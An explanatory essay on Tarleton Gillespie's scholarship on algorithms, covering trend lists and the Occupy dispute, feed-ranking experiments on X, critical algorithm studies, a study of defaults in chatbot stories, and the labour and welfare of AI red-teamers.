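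Website owners are now trying to do the same with AI answers. *C-SEO Bench* (2025), by Haritz Puerto and colleagues, tested methods for rewriting a page so that an AI search tool would feature it more prominently. The tests covered question answering and product recommendations, and varied how many competing pages used the same method. Most of the methods did little, and they often made a page's position worse. Ordinary search engine optimisation, which raises a page's place among the search results that the model reads before it answers, helped more. The gains also shrank as more pages used the same method. The experiment did not study how writers behave, but it suggests that much of the effort by competing sites will cancel out.

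Not everyone adapts on equal terms. Gillespie points out that some groups get a controlled look *backstage*. Advertisers learn enough to bid for placement, and outside developers get technical access under secrecy contracts, while ordinary users have to guess. The 2014 interview with Nieman Lab touched on BuzzFeed, a site known for headlines that spread well on Facebook. A publisher whose traffic falls can't easily tell whether Facebook changed its formula or readers lost interest, but a large publisher can meet with Facebook and strike a deal. In a smaller example, from the Santorum case, Google gave Sullivan an explanation that it never gave the public. X's release of its ranking weights has narrowed this gap, at least for people who can read code.

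### Calculated publics

A *networked public* is a group that people form themselves through social media, within the structure the technology sets. The Occupy Wall Street protesters who found one another on Twitter in 2011 formed one. A *calculated public* is a group that an algorithm computes and presents to users, such as Amazon's "customers like you". Gillespie's clearest example is Facebook's option to share a post with "friends of friends". Its members have never met as a group, and only Facebook could list them.

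A calculated public also differs from an opinion poll. The usual worry about a poll is whether its sample represents the population. A platform can count all of its users, so Gillespie asks why it counts them and what it gains from the picture of them it presents.

The order of a ranking can depend on the method of counting. Suppose topic A gets 10,000 posts an hour, which is normal for it, and topic B gets 2,000 when it normally gets 100. Ranking by volume puts A first, but ranking by growth, which divides the current number by the usual one, puts B first with a score of 20 to A's 1.

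| Topic | Usual posts per hour | Posts this hour | Growth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| B, some weeks later | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

Topic C shows why a list ranked by growth also needs a minimum volume. Without one, C would top the list with only thirty posts. Whoever sets the minimum decides how small a group can be and still appear. The last row is more troubling. If people keep discussing B at the same rate, that rate becomes the system's baseline, and B drops off the list even though nobody has lost interest.

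Twitter's algorithm probably kept #occupywallstreet off the trends list because it favored sudden spikes in activity, not because of the censorship that activists suspected. In *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?*, Gillespie describes Trends as then being a list of ten terms drawn from 250 million tweets a day. Public Radio Tulsa (2011) reported that thousands of tweets about the protests had appeared regularly for many weeks. Gillespie compared the algorithm to news editors who prefer the latest story to a continuing one. After police cleared the protesters' camp in Zuccotti Park in November, "Occupy Wall Street" trended in New York, but the hashtag still did not. Nieman Lab's *In which Occupy Wall Street (though not #occupywallstreet) finally trends on Twitter* (2011) took this as more evidence that the algorithm rewards "spikes over steadiness".

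Twitter never published its formula for Trends, so this explanation fits the evidence but is unproven. In the original post about the dispute, *Can an algorithm be wrong?* (Social Media Collective, 2011), Gillespie asks what people must believe the list represents if they think it can be wrong. The protesters treated the list as a statement of what the public cared about, and they wanted to be included.

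### Do rankings change how people see themselves?

Gillespie makes the stronger claim that these pictures can change how a group understands itself. The Occupy dispute shows only that people cared about the list. Two field experiments on X offer better evidence that rankings change people, though neither tests Gillespie's claim directly.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down for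 one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American attitudes. However, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.11-point difference runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

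In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would take someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

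In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of hostile post, whereas Gauthier and colleagues replaced the whole feed, so the two studies' results don't contradict each other. The University of St.Gallen suggests that party identity may also change too slowly to show up in a study of a few weeks.

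Partisanship is the closest either study came to measuring a group's sense of itself, and the studies found no effect on it. But Gillespie's claim is about groups that an algorithm puts together, and parties existed long before feeds. Neither team asked participants what they thought the public cared about, or whether they felt they belonged with the people whose posts they saw. They also didn't study trend lists or labels such as "customers like you". A direct test would be to show people different trend lists and ask them what others are concerned about. Both studies also changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most, so they can't show what would happen if a whole country's feeds changed at once.

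A better-known worry is about *filter bubbles*, the activist Eli Pariser's term for personalised feeds that shut out opposing views. In their review of earlier work, Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of them. Like-minded content was common on Facebook and Instagram, but researchers found no effect on users' attitudes. In a large experiment during the 2020 election, researchers replaced Meta's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and detected no change in polarisation or political views. That experiment could only measure what happens when people leave an algorithm they have already used for years. If other platforms work like X, much of the effect comes when people first start using the algorithm, and it persists through the accounts they follow.

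## Scholarly reception and use in debates on generative AI

The experiments on X measure what a feed does to its users. Much of the work closest to Gillespie's essay relies instead on fieldwork, interviews and history. This work was known as *critical algorithm studies* by November 2015, when Gillespie and Nick Seaver, an anthropologist who studied the makers of music recommendation software, published a reading list for it. The term covers research in the social sciences, humanities and law that treats algorithms as social and political objects.

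### Critical algorithm studies

The Social Media Collective's *"Critical algorithm studies" reading list* opened with 132 entries from sociology, anthropology, geography, communication, law and related fields. Gillespie and Seaver compiled it after noticing that scholars were publishing on algorithms without referring to similar work in neighbouring disciplines. They left out most writing by computer scientists, along with general work on big data and automation, and last updated the list in December 2016.

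The 2014 essay appears near the top of the list, among the "initial provocations". Below the overviews, Gillespie and Seaver sorted the literature by the kind of argument it makes. Some works examine the consequences of algorithms, such as bias, the loss of human judgment and the difficulty of holding anyone to account. Others link algorithms to particular ideologies, or map the software, data and organisations connected with them. A large part of the list concerns the people who design algorithms, live with them and talk about them, and the last category covers research methods.

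The entries on the list that Gillespie helped compile cover credit scores, plagiarism detectors, financial trading and the population models used in wildlife management. None of these filters the public information people see, so the field is much wider than the public relevance algorithms discussed in Gillespie's essay, and parts of it predate the essay. Inclusion on the list is also weak evidence of influence, because Gillespie helped choose the entries. Criticism is better evidence, and one critic used the essay's title as shorthand for a habit of the whole field.

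### The algorithmic drama

One critic, Malte Ziewitz, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell, wrote *Governing Algorithms* (2016) to introduce a journal issue that grew out of the 2013 New York conference where Gillespie had presented the essay. Ziewitz recalls that after two days of talks, a young man asked what an algorithm actually was, which Ziewitz thought was a good question.

Ziewitz argued that writers on algorithms tend to follow the script of a drama in two acts. In the first act, they present algorithms as powerful figures that run one area of life after another, from web search to welfare. They make "algorithms" the subject of verbs like "adjudicate" and add examples until algorithms seem relevant to everything. Ziewitz cites Gillespie at this point. In the second act, the writers find that they can't see how the algorithms work, so they call for disclosure, audits or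 reverse engineering. The secrecy then looks like further proof of power, and the drama starts again. Ziewitz summed up the drama's answer to the young man as "we don't know, but it surely is very powerful".

Historians and ethnographers who looked closely at credit scoring or Wikipedia's bots found so many other factors at work, from company history to website upkeep, that they could hardly say what the algorithm did by itself. In a study of the Arizona Stock Exchange that Ziewitz cites, the algorithm even made things clearer, because people had to spell out their theories to program it.

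Ziewitz proposed keeping the word "algorithm" as a *sensitizing concept*, the sociologist Herbert Blumer's term for an idea that suggests where to look without settling what one will find. Researchers would ask who brings up the algorithm in a particular dispute, and what they gain by it. Google's reply to Rick Santorum suits this treatment well because, whatever its software was doing, the company pointed to it to explain why nobody at Google needed to make a decision.

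The criticism fits the passages of Gillespie's essay that make algorithms sound in control. But Gillespie had warned against that view, and in 2016 he conceded that scholars, including himself, may have treated "the algorithm" as a force acting on the world.

Ziewitz's alternative also has a drawback. Someone who has been refused a bank loan wants to know which rule or record caused the refusal and who can change it, and they can't learn this from a study of how people use the word "algorithm". The secrecy that scholars describe also exists in practice. X kept its working weights from the public until August 2026, when it published them.

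### What the word refers to

Seaver's 2017 article "Algorithms as culture" disputes that "the algorithm" is a stable object. According to Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, Seaver objected to studies of algorithms *in* culture, which treat the algorithm as a separate technical object and ask how it and culture shape each other. At the company where Seaver did his fieldwork, people used "algorithm" loosely, for various properties of the whole system. He proposed studying algorithms *as* culture, where what people do with an algorithm is part of what it is, and different groups may use the same name for different things.

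Seaver (2018) also took up Ziewitz's idea of an algorithmic drama in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* He described critics who see algorithms as agents of a "procedural logic" that threatens to displace human judgment. Gillespie's essay uses nearly the same phrase.

On Seaver's view, the engineers' detector of sudden spikes and the Occupy protesters' gauge of public concern were both part of Twitter's Trends, whereas the usual view is that engineers built a single algorithm and the protesters misunderstood it. If Seaver is right, a researcher who studied only the code would miss the part that people fought over. Gillespie had partly taken this approach by including users' practices among the six dimensions. But an audit needs a stable object. The experiment with 1,120 synthetic accounts could compare two feeds on X because the software ranked posts in a definite way, whatever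 anyone believed about it. Seaver gives good reason to study more than the code, but much less reason to stop treating the code as something with its own effects.

In the final version of his keyword essay "Algorithm", published in 2016, Gillespie addressed the confusion by distinguishing how different groups use the word. To software engineers, an algorithm is just the steps that solve a problem once somebody has decided what the problem is and how to represent it. Social scientists often use the word for the whole system, including the data, the company and its staff. Much of the public takes it to mean something powerful and obscure, and companies can exploit this by attributing their own decisions to "the algorithm". The computer scientist Paul Dourish also distinguishes an algorithm from a program, which contains much that isn't algorithmic and has implementation limits that an abstract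 algorithm lacks.

These differences affect who gets the blame. In the Amazon case of 2009, the labels were wrong, but the ranking procedure treated them as its designers intended. An engineer who said the algorithm had worked and an author who said it had hidden gay books could both be telling the truth. They would recommend different repairs even though they agreed on all the facts.

### What chatbots leave unsaid

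An *unmarked category* is an identity that people assume when none is stated. "Wedding" usually means a straight wedding, and people add "gay" when they mean a gay one. The scholar Safiya Noble found the same pattern in search engines, where a Google search for "professional hairstyles" returned only pictures of white people. In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (2024), Gillespie asked what chatbots would write if a prompt left identity unstated.

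Gillespie wrote five prompts and ran each one 50 times on four tools: the free version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard, and Microsoft's Bing in its "balanced" and "creative" modes. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely next word, so a single answer is little evidence of what the tool usually writes. He collected the answers between 29 March and 14 April 2023. The tools refused 46 times, 41 of them on the prompt about a fight between a white man and a black man, which left 954 responses for him and his assistants to read and code.

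| Prompt | Responses | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Two people meet and fall in love | 198 | 1 clearly queer couple; 3 stories ended with a death |
| Parents object to a couple's marriage at a holiday gathering | 200 | 1 clearly queer couple; 139 set at Thanksgiving |
| Someone faces discrimination at work, then cooks a favourite meal | 200 | 195 female main characters; 23 vegetarian meals |
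| Police break up a fight between a white man and a black man | 159 | Police acted unreasonably in 3 |
| Riley, who was bullied in high school | 197 | "They" for Riley in 90; gender identity never the reason for the bullying |

Gillespie declines to present the counts as statistics, since another 200 runs might come out differently. The love stories are not a borderline case, though. Suppose the tools wrote a queer couple into one story in twenty. The chance of getting at most one such couple in 198 stories would be

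0.95¹⁹⁸ + 198 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹⁷ ≈ 0.0004,

or less than one in two thousand. (This treats the four tools as one and the runs as independent.)

The stories varied in other ways, but within limits. Meals came from Italy, India, West Africa and the Philippines, but all but seven of the 376 jobs named in the love stories were white-collar. In stories about Riley, Bing's creative mode avoided pronouns to the point of twice producing the word "Rileyself". Gillespie takes this as a sign that the company had adjusted the tool to handle gender carefully. The plots did not show similar care, as Riley was usually bullied for being shy or different and never for race, class or disability.

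Gillespie's study shows that the tools had strong defaults. He didn't give the same prompts to human writers, though, so he can't show that chatbots are more conventional than the people whose writing they were trained on.

Users who want a queer love story can ask for one, and when Gillespie requested a story about two men who fall in love, he got one every time. He argues that visibility still matters because it also affects people who would never ask. A straight reader who comes across a gay couple in an ordinary romance learns that such couples are part of ordinary life, and a story written to order for a gay reader can't do that. People also tend to keep defaults, especially those so familiar that they don't notice a choice. This argument is stronger for writing that other people will read than for a bedtime story that a parent generates for one child, although even that parent may never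 think to ask for anything else.

Designers who change the defaults must decide how many love stories should be queer. They could match the share of queer people in the population, but would have to choose which country's population to use. Gillespie thinks no figure can be right for everyone and objects that a few design teams at a few companies choose it. A chatbot could instead ask users about their characters before it writes. That would remind users that they have a choice, but they would soon tire of questions about age, religion and income.

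People also find it harder to object to a default they can't see. The Occupy protesters could all look at the same trends list and see that their hashtag was missing. But if 198 people had each asked for one of Gillespie's love stories, 197 would have received one about a straight or apparently straight couple, and none would have had reason to suspect a pattern. The remaining person might have taken the story for a mistake or for proof of a political agenda. Finding the pattern required running the same prompts many times, which ordinary users don't do.

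Gillespie calls the exercise an "algorithmic poke" rather than a full audit. He used his own account, wrote in English from the United States, and could not rule out that the tools had tailored their answers to him. He did not study what people did with the tools' output. He works for Microsoft, which made two of the four versions he tested, and states that nobody there commissioned or reviewed the research. The results do not favor Microsoft, since both of the clearly queer couples came from Google's Bard. The companies have since replaced the models behind all four tools, so his counts from spring 2023 do not show what a current chatbot would write.

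### Who tests the models

AI companies look for outputs they consider harmful partly by *red-teaming*, or deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce such outputs. The term comes from American military exercises in which some soldiers played the enemy, which during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. In the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare this work with content moderation, the subject of Gillespie's 2018 book. They present no new data. All four worked at Microsoft and state that they drew on no internal information. The final version, with "problem" in place of "challenge" in the title, appeared in February 2026 in Communications of the ACM (2026), a computing magazine. It addressed computer scientists, whose work Gillespie and Seaver had mostly left off their reading list.

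The comparison between red teaming and content moderation starts with who decides what counts as harm. Social media companies first left this to engineers and other employees, who relied on gut feeling and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Red teams look for much the same things as moderators, such as hate speech and material about self-harm, but AI companies rarely explain how they chose what to look for, so outsiders can't tell what is missing.

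The people who do this work vary widely. Company employees have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse the task or speak publicly about what they find. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4, Anthropic used several hundred crowdworkers in early tests, and more than 2,000 volunteers tested chatbots at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues expect companies to shift more of this work to contractors, often overseas, as they did with content moderation.

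Data & Society, a research institute that hosted Gillespie on a panel about red-teaming, is more hopeful about public participation, which it sees as a chance to bring more communities into AI governance. Gillespie and colleagues agree that a wider range of testers would notice more, but warn that asking people from marginalised groups, often without pay, to explain their own mistreatment can become exploitative.

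Red-teaming can also cause psychological harm. A moderator judges what other people have posted, whereas a red-teamer may have to think like a harasser or a racist, and do it well. Some suffer *moral injury*, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues also identify playing the malicious actor as something earlier technologies did not require of their testers. Support may not reach those who need it. The organisers of one event judged it safe because nobody had used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may avoid a therapist because of stigma.

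Only the moderators' side of the analogy is well documented. Doctors have diagnosed moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, and moderators have sued their employers. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that little research exists on red-teamers. An engineer who tests a model for an afternoon has far less exposure than a moderator who reviews violent videos all day, so the harm may be concentrated among contractors who do the work full time. The essay is weaker on priorities. Gillespie and colleagues complain that many red teams worry more about "ungrounded, existential risks" than about present harms, but they give no argument that those risks are ungrounded.

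### From ranking to generating

In *Beyond the hype*, a review of three books on algorithms and culture, Bucher (2025) complains that students, journalists and policymakers talk about AI as if the words "algorithm" and "data" had never existed. She argues that AI still runs on algorithms, and that people who treat it as wholly new throw away decades of research. Bucher, who has built her career on critical algorithm studies, is right that people are forgetting this research. But Gillespie's work isn't relevant to every system that runs on algorithms, such as payroll software, so researchers have to judge whether the older work applies to each question about AI.

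According to the abstract in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Tarleton Gillespie Keynote Talk*, Gillespie argued in his keynote "Question. Answer. Repeat." that the habit of typing a request and receiving a reply goes back through search engines to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies did not have to present generative AI as a chatbot, and he suggests that doing so may have been an "original sin". The chat format encourages people to relate to the software as a persona, much as they do to a puppet or a celebrity, and draws attention away from the company behind it.

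Of the six dimensions, patterns of inclusion carries over most easily, because somebody still decides which texts to collect, though a language model, unlike a search engine, can make up for a missing text by imitating similar ones. Relevance fits less well, since a public relevance algorithm selects existing content, while a chatbot composes text. Some chatbots do both, which makes the selection harder to see. In two of the Riley stories, Bing had searched the web and used details from a news report about a real Riley, a bullied girl who had taken her own life, as part of the fiction. A search engine would have shown the report as a link.

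Of Gillespie's concepts, calculated publics applies least well to generative AI, at least to a chatbot that answers one person at a time. The chatbot doesn't show users a list of what others care about or place them in a group of "customers like you", so they have no shared picture of a public to accept or dispute.

Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who served as acting director of the White House science office under President Biden, doubts that the interface is the right place to look for power over generative AI. In a 2026 essay she grants that ChatGPT is a platform, with outside developers and a store for their products, but suggests that this may be the least important thing about it. She locates power instead in chip factories, minerals, energy, water and export controls, which she says governments and companies govern closely while the public has little say. With social media, she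 argues, people could at least name the company and the executive and contest a published policy.

This is a serious gap in Gillespie's framework, which begins with data collection and leaves out the manufacture of processors. Whoever controls the chips can decide which companies get to train a large model. But export controls don't explain why only two of the 398 couples in Gillespie's stories were clearly queer. To explain that, a researcher has to examine the training data and the companies' later adjustments, and ask who chose them, as Gillespie asked about Twitter's trends list.
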